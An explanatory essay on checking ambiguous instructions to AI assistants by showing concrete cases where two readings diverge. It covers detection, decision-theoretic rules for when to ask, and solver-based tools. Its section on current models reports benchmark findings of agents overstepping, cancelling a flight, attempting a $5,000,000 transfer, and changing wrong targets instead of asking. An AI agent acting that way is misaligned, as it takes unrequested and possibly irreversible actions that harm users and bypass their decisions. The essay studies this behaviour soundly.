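# Should an AI check its instructions by showing cases where two readings diverge?

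## What the check is and how it differs from other ways of asking

People give AI assistants instructions in ordinary language, which can often be understood in more than one way. A *reading* is one way of understanding an instruction, definite enough to determine the right action in every situation. When two readings are plausible, the assistant can describe a concrete situation where they lead to different actions, called a *separating case*, and ask the user which action is right. The assistant then infers the intended reading from the user's answer.

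Take the instruction "Archive emails from clients I haven't replied to in 30 days." At least three readings fit it:

- Reading A: archive each unanswered client email that is more than 30 days old.
- Reading B: archive all mail from any client to whom the user has not written for 30 days.
- Reading C: archive every client thread in which nobody has written for 30 days.

Readings A and B both come from the grammar, since "I haven't replied to" can modify "emails" or "clients". Reading C comes more from a guess about purpose. Someone who wants a tidy inbox may want dormant conversations out of it and not care much who wrote last.

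For many emails, the choice of reading makes no difference. If a client wrote once, two months ago, and never got an answer, that email goes to the archive under all three readings. The readings give different results for people like Ana and Ben. Ana wrote yesterday, and the user last wrote to her 40 days ago. Ben sent an email 35 days ago that the user never answered, and he followed up in the same thread yesterday. The user wrote to him about another matter 5 days ago.

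| | Ana's email from yesterday | Ben's email from 35 days ago |
|---|---|---|
| Reading A | keep | archive |
| Reading B | archive | keep |
| Reading C | keep | keep |

Suppose an assistant asks, "Ana wrote yesterday, but you last wrote to her 40 days ago. Should her email go to the archive?" This question tests reading B against the other two. If the user says yes, only B remains, and if the user says no, the assistant can ask about Ben's old email to decide between A and C. Two descriptions of the instruction that never lead to different actions count as one reading. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), a work on uncertainty in language models, applies a similar standard to questions. Under its prompt, the model should list interpretations only if each leads to a different correct answer.

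### Other ways to handle the same instruction

The easiest course is to pick the most likely reading and act on it without comment. Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the model should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, taken "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several. A silent guess serves the user well when one reading is far more likely than the rest, but a wrong guess can go unnoticed. If the assistant acts on reading B and the user meant A, Ana's message disappears from the inbox and the user has no reason to look for it. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one meaning for a term that has several legitimate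 ones. They accept that models often have to choose in order to be useful, but one possible harm they list is that the user no longer sees the alternatives. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, found that without a hint that a query is ambiguous, recent models mostly answer at once, often on a wrong assumption.

An assistant can also act and say what it assumed. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" If the model replies that the *flight* from Venice, *Italy*, to Paris, *France*, takes 1 hour and 50 minutes, a user who meant to drive from Venice in California to Paris in Texas sees the mistake immediately. In the mailbox example, the assistant might report that it archived client emails more than 30 days old that had no reply. To catch a mistake, the user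 has to read the report and think of Ben, and by then the archiving is done. The delay matters little here because the user can undo archiving, but it would matter a great deal if the assistant had deleted or sent emails.

An open question, such as "What do you mean by 'haven't replied to'?", doesn't suggest any readings, so the answer can reveal one the assistant had not thought of. But the user has to come up with a rule, and the reply may be no clearer than the instruction. For example, the reply "You know, clients I haven't got back to in a month" fits both A and B, just as the original instruction did.

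Paraphrases leave the user less to work out: "Do you mean emails you haven't answered, clients you haven't written to, or threads that have gone quiet?" The user sees that there is a choice and can make it in a word. But the user is still judging a description, and someone who picks "clients I haven't written to" may not foresee that Ana's message from yesterday will go. The list may also omit the right reading, which is why *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) recommends multiple-choice interpretations with room for a free reply.

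Finally, the assistant can carry out every reading. This works well for a question of fact, because the assistant can give an answer for each interpretation and let the user take the one that fits. But it can't archive the same mailbox in three different ways at once. It could draw up three lists of emails to archive, though the user would then have to search them for a difference, which a separating case shows directly.

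An assistant can also combine these approaches. It can show the case of Ana beside two paraphrases, or archive the emails on which all the readings agree and ask only about the rest. Researchers have compared the approaches, and the concrete case did not always do better.

### Which kinds of unclear instruction a case can settle

In everyday speech, "ambiguous" covers several different problems, and showing cases where two readings diverge helps with some more than others. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that linguists distinguish ambiguity from vagueness, underspecification and subjectivity.

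A word or sentence is ambiguous in the strict sense when it has several definite meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the word "bat" as an example. A sentence can also be ambiguous because its parts combine in more than one way, as in the email instruction. Separating cases suit this kind of ambiguity best because there are a few definite readings, each has consequences, and the user usually had one of them in mind.

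Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary. "Bald" has one meaning, but some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. A term can be both ambiguous and vague. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and that even if someone settles on emotional harm, it is still unclear which cases qualify. In the email instruction, the vague word is "clients", which may or may not include a company that had one trial call last spring and never signed anything. The user's answer settles that case and perhaps very similar ones, but the rest of the boundary stays as unclear as before. An assistant can get further by proposing definite cut-offs, such as "anyone who has signed a contract" and "anyone who has ever paid an invoice", and looking for a contact that one includes and the other excludes. The user may never have had a cut-off in mind,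 in which case the answer is a new decision.

An underspecified instruction leaves open something the assistant must settle to do the task, though its words can be clear. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man with three sisters says he will visit "one of my sisters"; the phrase has one meaning but doesn't specify which sister. The email instruction doesn't specify whether to include messages on which the user was only copied. A case can settle this because there are only two plausible ways to fill the gap. A case doesn't help when the missing item could be almost anything. If the instruction is "Send Ben the invoice for the agreed amount" and the assistant has no record of the amount, it should ask for the figure. *LHAW* (2026), which concerns AI agents on long tasks, uses "underspecification" only for gaps of this kind, where the agent cannot succeed without the missing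 information, and treats requests with several valid interpretations separately. *Clarifying Ambiguities* (2025) similarly distinguishes between working out which interpretation of a search query applies and getting the user to add detail.

Whether an assistant should ask about a gap in its instructions depends on what the user wants. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish four situations. The user may have a clear intention and rely on context to convey it, or may have a latent preference that surfaces only on seeing results. The user may also be delegating, like a manager who says "handle the deployment" and trusts the engineer's judgement, or may be indifferent. A separating case can reveal a clear intention and can help a latent preference form. If the user is delegating, the question hands back a decision that the user wanted the assistant to make, although some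 choices would still be unacceptable. If the user is indifferent, the assistant gains nothing by asking, since either action would do.

A model's failure to understand a clear request is a different problem. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The phrase could mean several things, but hardly anyone would use it to mean that. The assistant can build a separating case only from its *candidate readings*, the readings it is still considering. If its only candidate is deletion, it has no second reading to compare and deletes the files. A preview of the planned action would give the user a chance to object, and so would a rule that the assistant must confirm before it deletes anything.

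All of these problems concern the task. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them from cases where the task is clear but the input is not. A model asked who "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone" has a clear task but lacks the information to do it. The archiving assistant has the same problem with an email signed only "B.", and asking more questions about the instruction would not help.

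### Why show a case, and the first doubt about it

The argument for the method is that people often recognise what they want more easily than they can state it. Boehm's *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (1988) recommended building an early working version of the software for users who cannot describe what they want but say "I'll know it when I see it". Even people who have a full description tend to leave parts out. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which hired annotators had to convey fully specified instructions through a chat interface, and conveyed everything only 34% of the time.

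More direct evidence comes from Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent, then asked about ten features such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could state a preference, ask to see examples, or ask for a technical explanation. Nobody could state a preference on all ten. After asking for and getting examples, participants gave a preference 85% of the time, compared with 75% for explanations. These figures count any preference a participant wrote down, so they measure whether people could answer, not whether they would have been happy with the sweater. A neckline is also easier to picture than the effects of a rule on a mailbox. And since some participants wanted an explanation instead, an example alone will not be enough for everyone.

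Participants in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), a study of interfaces that draw out what people want, likewise expressed most of their preferences after the interface had shown them something to react to. This supports the method, but *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) acknowledges that suggestions shape preferences as well as reveal them. A user who had never thought about clients like Ana may form a view because the assistant asked. This seems harmless, even useful, for an archiving rule, but it means the choice of case can influence the answer.

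The first doubt about the method is that one answer may not reveal the rule behind it. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe a user, Alice, who wants to blur every face but her own in a photo collection. She edits one photo as an example, but her edit also fits "blur everyone who isn't smiling", "blur everyone who isn't blonde" and "blur everyone except the person on the left". *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020) calls examples a "notoriously ambiguous" way to specify a program, and notes that even a heavily engineered system may need as many as seven examples to find the right program. The problem is worse for the email user, whose yes about Ana might mean reading B, or might mean that Ana is a difficult client whose mail the user would archive on any pretext.

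Choosing good examples is part of the answer. In the tests by Tamkin and colleagues, each sentence had two features that could explain its label. For instance, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. One example of each label was not enough to tell which feature mattered, and more examples helped to the extent that the two features did not always occur together. In a separating case, the assistant deliberately chooses an example where the rival explanations give different results, so it should be more informative than an example the user happens to supply.

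A case can also have more than two outcomes. Barnaby and colleagues built a tool that would separate four possible rules by asking Alice one question about an imaginary photo. The photo shows Alice, who is blonde and smiling; a smiling, dark-haired person on the far left; and a blonde person who isn't smiling. The tool would ask which faces should stay clear. "Only Alice" would indicate her real rule, "Alice and the person on the left" the rule about smiling, and "Alice and the other blonde" the rule about hair. The rule about position would keep only the person on the left clear, so the matching answer is "none of the above".

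The same method works for the mailbox. The assistant describes Ana and Ben together and asks which of the two emails should go to the archive. "Only Ana's" points to B, "only Ben's" to A, and "neither" to C. If the user says "both", no candidate fits, and the user's intention is a *missing reading*, one that the assistant had not considered. "Neither" does not prove C, because a user who wants to archive threads in which the *client* has been silent for 30 days, whatever the user has sent since, would give the same answer. The assistant learns only which of its candidates fit the answer, and the correct reading may not be among them.

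### Where the method comes from

The check draws on three research traditions. The first is active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples a person should label. Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from examples or descriptions, borrowed this idea to pick inputs on which candidate programs disagree. Second, requirements engineering, the part of software development that works out what a system should do, contributed prototypes and worked scenarios. Third, research on search engines and dialogue systems contributed the study of clarifying questions, which are any questions put to a user to find out what a request means. The approach has since spread to legal texts. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) turns disagreements between formal versions of a law into factual scenarios for a lawyer to examine.

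In December 2024 Stoica and colleagues proposed a version for language models. Their example is a request for a Java program that counts how often the word "The" occurs in a file. The request does not specify whether "the" with a small letter counts, although the capital is a hint. They suggest having the model write many programs for the same request, expecting some to be case-sensitive and others not. The user would then be shown where the programs differ, and so realise what the request left out. To make differences more likely, one can increase the randomness of the model's output, use several models, ask for several programming languages or reword the request. In a more advanced version, the model would also advise the user to specify whether capitals matter.

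This was an untested proposal, and it leaves open how to show the difference. A programmer can compare two pieces of code. Anyone else would do better with a sample line of text, such as being asked whether the program should count one or two in "The cat saw the dog". Stoica and colleagues also warn that different outputs do not always mean the request was ambiguous, because a clear request can have several correct answers, as when two driving routes tie for the fastest.

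## Deciding whether an instruction needs checking

Most instructions have only one plausible reading, and every question takes some of the user's time. Before asking, an assistant has to find out whether a second reading is plausible and whether a mistake would be serious enough to justify the interruption. It can look for a second reading with the program comparison that Stoica and colleagues proposed. Other researchers had built a working version of that method the year before.

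### Looking for disagreement

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is based on the idea that when a request is clear, the programs a language model writes for it will behave alike, even if their code looks different. "Write a function to sort a list of elements" doesn't give the direction, so some programs will sort upwards and others downwards. The system first prompts the model for difficult test inputs, then creates many more by making small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. It samples several programs for the request and runs them on these inputs. If the programs' outputs match, the user gets one of the programs. If they don't, the system groups the programs by their outputs, takes one from each group, and prompts the model to work out why they differ and write questions for the user.

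The system flagged 140 of the 427 problems in a set of short Python tasks and generated an average of 2.85 questions per flagged problem. Ten people with at least three years of Python experience answered the questions, and the share of problems that GPT-4 solved rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every request, reached 73.77%. Mu and colleagues gave the participants unit tests with the expected outputs to show what the imaginary user wanted, and then used unit tests to score the programs. An ordinary user would probably see a smaller gain, because they would have to answer the questions without such tests.

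The method also depends on its test inputs, because it detects an ambiguity only if they include a case where the readings give different results. For example, ascending and descending sorts give the same result on a one-item list.

An assistant can't run most instructions as programs. For ordinary text, Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, proposed Intent-Sim, which estimates how uncertain the user's intention is. The model writes one clarifying question about the request and then answers it ten times in the user's place. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the uncertainty is the entropy of the groups:

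H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of the simulated answers is 0 when they all agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two meanings. Zhang and Choi give the example of translating "There, on the trunk" into French. The trunk was part of a car in 60% of the simulated answers and a storage chest in 40%, which gives 0.97 bits. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the answers referred to awards won and 20% to nominations, which gives 0.72 bits.

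Zhang and Choi tested whether these scores pick out the right requests when the assistant may ask about only 10% of them. Choosing at random would give about 10% of the improvement from clarifying every request. Zhang and Choi claimed in their 2023 preprint that Intent-Sim doubled the gain of random choice, but they left this claim out of the abstract of the published version, *Clarify When Necessary* (2025). Across six combinations of task and model, Intent-Sim obtained between 6% and 24% of the full improvement. It more than doubled the random figure in one combination and fell below it in another. The models were GPT-3 and two versions of Llama 2, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

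More recent work has kept the idea but changed what it compares. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguous software requirements increase disagreement both between different models and between repeated outputs of the same model. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses proof instead of test inputs. A model translated each of 64 requirements for hemodialysis into formal logic five times. An SMT solver, a program that can prove two formulas equivalent or find a situation where they differ, then compared the translations and flagged 12 requirements. One recurring problem was overlapping ranges. For example, two requirements set air-detection thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which applies at exactly 200. The solver produces the disputed situation, so the user gets a separating case along with the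 warning.

After a round of clarification guided by the solver, the translations of all 64 requirements agreed. The model now translates the text consistently, but only the people who wrote the requirements can say whether the new wording matches what they meant.

### When disagreement misleads

A model's outputs can differ because the instruction is ambiguous or because the model is bad at the task. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from the input *aleatoric* and uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge *epistemic*. The user can resolve an ambiguity by clarifying the instruction, but that won't fix the model's lack of knowledge.

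Suppose the assistant writes ten scripts for the email instruction, and six of them archive Ben's 35-day-old email while four keep it. The entropy is 0.97 bits. To find the cause, the assistant can spell out each reading and write several more scripts for each one. If every script for reading A archives the email and every script for B or C keeps it, the disagreement comes from the instruction. If the scripts still split six to four under each reading, the fault is more likely in how they count days. In symbols, the part due to ambiguity is

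H(action) − average of H(action given a reading).

This is 0.97 bits in the first case and 0 in the second. Several methods for language models use this calculation, but *From Answers to Interpretations* proves that it can overestimate or underestimate ambiguity. A model may respond differently to two wordings of the same reading, which makes a clear request look ambiguous. Or it may know so little that it makes the same guess under every reading, which makes an ambiguous request look clear.

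Its proposed remedy is to leave out the answers. The model lists possible clarifications, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures the entropy of the groups. On three benchmarks, this raised the average AUROC from 60.85 to 63.34. AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen ambiguous input scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The method also uses 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens, but 63 is still a weak result for an assistant that has to decide whether to interrupt someone.

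Leaving out the answers can lead an AI to check instructions that don't need it. *From Answers to Interpretations* counts "What is the tallest building in the world?" as ambiguous because height could be measured to the highest occupied floor or to the tip of the spire, even if the same building is tallest by both measures. It makes more sense for the AI to list the readings first, so that gaps in its knowledge don't hide any, and then discard differences that don't affect the action.

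A model's answers can also agree when an instruction is ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that common uncertainty scores are lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the model gets wrong. One reason is that a generic reply can fit several interpretations, so the model assigns it a high probability and the score is low. In *Ambiguity Resolution in Text-to-Structured Data Mapping*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B for two interpretations of a request to show all Spanish-speaking gate agents and pilots, and it gave two that meant the same thing. When they put a meaningless placeholder before "pilots", the model also produced the second reading, in which the pilots can speak any language. But the sentence came from a collection of known ambiguities, and an assistant with a new instruction wouldn't know where to put the placeholder.

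Disagreement among a model's outputs is also an unreliable sign of its mistakes. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a proof that consistency-based scores are guaranteed to track a model's ignorance only when the input is unambiguous. An assistant should therefore treat diverging outputs as a reason to investigate, and ask the user only if it can state the readings that cause the difference.

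### Ambiguity that people don't notice

Many sentences have a second reading that nobody would choose. Requirements engineers call an ambiguity *innocuous* if different people read the text the same way and *nocuous* if they read it differently. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2010) use these terms in *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity*, taking them from earlier work by Chantree, Willis and others.

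To measure this, the researchers showed phrases from real requirements documents to 17 computing professionals. For "security and privacy requirements", 12 thought "requirements" went with both words, one thought it went only with "privacy", and four called the phrase ambiguous. The most popular reading therefore got 71% of the judgements. The professionals agreed much less about "electrical characteristics and interface". Four applied "electrical" to both nouns, four only to "characteristics", and nine called the phrase ambiguous.

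How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on what the text is for. Yang and colleagues suggest tolerating less in documents for safety-critical systems than in cookbooks. They set an *ambiguity threshold* and call a phrase nocuous if no reading gets a larger share of the judgements than the threshold. The phrase "security and privacy requirements" is innocuous at a threshold of 60% and nocuous at 80%. In a second set of 200 phrases containing pronouns, more than 60% were nocuous at thresholds of 90% and above, but fewer than eight phrases were at 40% and below.

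Sampling a model many times is an easy substitute for asking 17 people, but the samples are not independent, because they share any bias the model has toward one reading. Even real agreement among readers doesn't establish what the author meant, since the person who wrote the email instruction may hold the minority reading.

### When a question is worth its cost

Some misunderstandings are much worse than others, but a threshold on agreement treats them all alike. A better rule, from decision theory, is to ask when the *value of asking*, the expected loss that the answer lets the assistant avoid, is greater than the burden of interrupting the user.

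Suppose that, for the email instruction, the assistant assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to readings A, B and C. Confusing A with C causes a loss of 1, because they differ on old emails. Confusing B with either of them causes a loss of 10, because B can remove a message that a client sent yesterday. The expected loss of each action is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

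| | User meant A (0.5) | User meant B (0.3) | User meant C (0.2) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on A | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Act on B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Act on C | 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.5 |

The best guess is A, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2. An answer that settled which reading is right would reduce the loss to 0, so it is worth 3.2. No question about the instruction can be worth more than this, and one that rules out only some of the readings may be worth less. If an interruption adds a loss of 1, the assistant should ask when it has a question worth more than 1. If an interruption adds a loss of 4, it should act on A without asking.

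Almost all of the 3.2 comes from reading B. If the assistant were sure that the user meant either A or C and thought them equally likely, its uncertainty would be 1 bit but its expected loss only 0.5. In the Model Spec's desktop example, an assistant that was 95% sure the user wanted the files deleted would have an uncertainty of 0.29 bits. But if deleting them by mistake were a loss of 100, its expected loss would be 5, ten times that of the first case. If an interruption were a loss of 1, a rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" would get both cases wrong.

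For the same reason, the most plausible reading isn't always the best one to act on. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, which is A in the table. If the probabilities were instead 0.35 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.25 for C, the most plausible reading would be B, but acting on B would have an expected loss of 6, compared with 4.25 for acting on A. An assistant that has to guess should consider expected loss as well as plausibility. It should also be more willing to ask when acting on the most likely reading would do the most harm if that reading were wrong.

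Asking is more valuable before an irreversible action because nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. Suppose the user would notice half of the wrongly archived emails and restore them with no trouble. The expected loss of acting on A then falls from 3.2 to 1.6, which is less than the loss of 2 from interrupting the user, so the assistant should go ahead. If the instruction said "delete" and the mailbox had no way to recover messages, the expected loss would stay at 3.2 and the assistant should ask. The actual losses would also be higher, since deleting a client's message is worse than misplacing it.

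The calculation can be badly wrong if the list of readings is incomplete. An assistant that never thought of B would divide the probability between A and C, giving 0.71 to A and 0.29 to C. It would put its expected loss at 0.29 and see no point in asking, though the actual expected loss would still be about ten times greater. A rule that the assistant must confirm every deletion guards against this kind of oversight.

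*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned the rule into a procedure for language models. The model estimates the probability of each possible intention and proposes some questions with a fixed set of answers. For each question, it simulates the possible replies, calculates how much each would improve its final choice, and averages the results. It then subtracts a penalty for asking. If any question still has a positive value, the model asks the one with the highest value; otherwise it acts. After a reply, it updates the probabilities and repeats the process.

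Dong and colleagues tried this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. In the shopping task, they removed details from requests, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" became "buy a t-shirt". Across different penalties per question, the procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The researchers chose the penalty for a question and the reward for a correct result, but an assistant dealing with a real mailbox would have to estimate both.

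How disruptive an interruption will be is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on timing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments on human attention which found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their tasks, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one. A question that barely disrupts a user who is still typing instructions may be much more disruptive an hour later.

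Needless questions may also make the useful ones less effective. Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests, and it introduced a more automatic mode in response to "approval fatigue". Someone who approves nearly everything may stop reading the requests, and would then probably approve a dangerous one too. A question that shows a separating case is harder to answer without thinking if both answers are plausible, but it would lose this advantage if the assistant asked about every email.

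### What current models do

Many models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to look for ambiguity, but they seldom ask for clarification when just given the question to answer. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether each one was ambiguous, but the models nearly always answered when asked only for an answer. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, included a clarifying question in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less often.

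The gap is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labelled every question ambiguous would identify 100% of the ambiguous ones. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5, and the prompt told them to answer. A wrong guess about who played Annie also does little harm, so answering at once may often be the right decision.

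The same excuse doesn't apply to agents, which can delete files or send money. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask on the other, which differs only in a single detail that makes acting wrong. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5% overall. On the pairs where the requested action was ambiguous, scores ranged from 19.2% for GPT-4o to 53.3% for GLM-5.

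By the rule above, agents should be more careful when their actions change something, but Liu and colleagues found almost no difference. On the task versions where the agent should have held back, it refused or asked in 63% of those that involved changes and 62% of those that only called for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 when they should have held back, and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. A test that checked only the final balance would have counted these attempts as safe.

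*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of missing information make agents stop and ask. Its benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 tasks from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Each task comes in 32 versions with the same environment and correct action. The versions vary in how clearly the instruction states the action, how precisely it identifies the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. Agents could act without approval, and a program then compared the system before and after to see whether they had changed the wrong thing or too much.

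Across five combinations of model and coding tool, agents overstepped in 27.0–46.3% of all runs and in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. How precisely the instruction identified its target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs with an action were fully correct, but when it used a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several candidates, as few as 8.6% were. The potential damage hardly affected whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would spread.

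How often the agents asked depended on both the model and the tool it ran in. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% in Claude Code. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex tool but only 10.5% in OpenCode, an alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. If so, developers could get some agents to ask more often by changing the tool, without retraining the model, though those agents may also ask more needless questions.

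Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but not steadily more often as the intended action became vaguer. With Haiku in Claude Code, the rate of asking rose to 63.1% at the second-vaguest level and fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that an agent with several possible targets can list them and ask which one the user means, whereas with a vague intention it has nothing concrete to ask about. A separating case could give the agent something concrete to ask about, if it can work out what the competing intentions might be.

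## Finding the rival readings and a case that separates them

An assistant that suspects a second reading still has to put the readings into words and find a situation in which they disagree. The work has five steps:

1. Produce several candidate readings.
2. Merge the ones that always lead to the same action.
3. Search for a situation in which the remaining readings lead to different actions.
4. Apply each reading to that situation to confirm that they do.
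5. Describe the situation to the user in plain words.

Most working tools handle code or other formal languages, where a computer can do much of the merging, searching and checking.

### Getting readings that differ

The simplest way to get several readings is to sample one model repeatedly with some randomness. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, lists three other ways. One is to use different models, which may interpret the same text differently because their training differs. Another is to have a program make small changes to one candidate, such as turning "at least" into "more than". Better still, the changes can match mistakes people are known to make. Prasad and colleagues consider about four candidates a good default, since a longer list may tire the user.

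An assistant can also ask a model for different readings, but the results need checking. When Hu and colleagues asked for two readings, they got the same one twice. *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis* (Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which crowd workers accepted only 32% of the readings that a language model proposed for ambiguous English sentences. Newer models should do better.

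It may help to list the undecided points first and build the readings from them. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) does this for a request to make a software feature "asynchronous without breaking existing assistants". The undecided points are what counts as completion, which existing programs must keep working, and for how long. Each combination of answers is a possible reading, so a few undecided points can produce many readings.

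Rewording the instruction is riskier. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's paraphrase may settle the ambiguity before anyone has measured it. "Clients I haven't replied to" might come back as "clients I have not written to", which is reading B. If every paraphrase makes the same choice, readings A and C never appear.

### Using two formal languages

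Samples from one model often share the same mistakes, and more samples don't fix that. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, tried to prevent this by making a model write each specification in two different formal languages. For every task, they sampled ten specifications, cut them into fragments and built two small languages from them. Both languages could express all ten specifications, but the same specification had a different structure in each, so the model couldn't reuse the structure of one answer when writing the other. The model then wrote ten specifications in each language, and the researchers accepted one only if a solver proved it equivalent to a specification in the other language.

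The aim was to find correct specifications, but the comparison also exposed an ambiguity in HumanEval/154, a task from a standard set of Python exercises. The task is to check whether a word or any of its rotations appears inside another word. (Moving the first letter of "abc" to the end gives the rotation "bca".) The task description does not cover the case where the word to look for is empty.

Dai and colleagues first had the model Qwen3.6-Flash write specifications directly in a standard logical language. Of the 22 valid ones, 13 had the same meaning, which makes the answer for "abc" and the empty word True, as in the benchmark's reference solution. Two shared another meaning, which makes it False, and the other seven all differed from one another. Eight of ten specifications in the first new language required False, while all ten in the second required True.

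An assistant that sampled only in the second language would have asked nothing, because its samples all agreed. Samples in the first language strongly agreed on the opposite answer. Comparing the two sets gives the assistant a question for the user: "Should the function return True when the second word is empty?"

The researchers noticed this single case while checking their results by hand. Across the whole experiment, using two languages made shared mistakes somewhat rarer. Among pairs of incorrect specifications, the proportion with the same meaning fell from 25.23% to 21.88% on one set of tasks and from 10.07% to 5.72% on another. When Dai and colleagues built each language from a different half of the samples, without requiring different structures, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15% in relative terms. An assistant that simply writes an instruction once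 as a program and once as a table may therefore gain less.

### Merging readings that behave alike

For some formal languages, a computer can decide exactly whether two candidates mean the same thing. PICK, the tool that Prasad and colleagues built, merges expressions that accept the same things, but keeps all the versions so the user can pick the clearest.

No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so tools usually group the candidates by their outputs on test inputs, as ClarifyGPT does. *Semantic Voting* (2026) uses a model to list categories of input, such as "an empty list" or "a list with all negative numbers", and then to generate several examples of each. A category for empty words would have exposed the problem in HumanEval/154, as long as both readings were among the candidates.

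Groups based on tests are provisional. *DIFUZZI* (2026) scores two programs by the share of tested inputs on which they behave alike, so a perfect score means only that no tested input separated them. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) groups programs even when their behaviour is only close. This helps it choose one good program from many, but it would be a mistake when looking for rival readings. Two readings that differ on one input in a hundred could end up in the same group, even though that input may be the one the user cares about.

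### Solving for the difference

Suppose a shop's rules are "Members get 20% off. Shipping is free on orders of at least $50." The $50 could refer to the price before or after the discount. For a member whose goods cost x dollars before the discount, the two readings correspond to two small programs:

- P1(x): shipping is free if x ≥ 50
- P2(x): shipping is free if 0.8x ≥ 50

A solver like the one that checked the hemodialysis requirements can look for a price at which P1(x) ≠ P2(x). P1 gives free shipping from $50 and P2 from $62.50, so every solution satisfies

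50 ≤ x < 62.5.

The solver might return an awkward figure such as $57.31. If it must find a multiple of 10 above 50, the only solution is 60. Running both programs on 60 confirms that P1 makes shipping free and P2 doesn't, because the member pays $48. The assistant can then ask, "A member orders goods worth $60 and pays $48 after the discount. Is shipping free?"

The solver can also merge equivalent readings. If a third candidate gives free shipping when x ≥ 62.5, the solver will prove that the candidate and P2 give the same result at every price.

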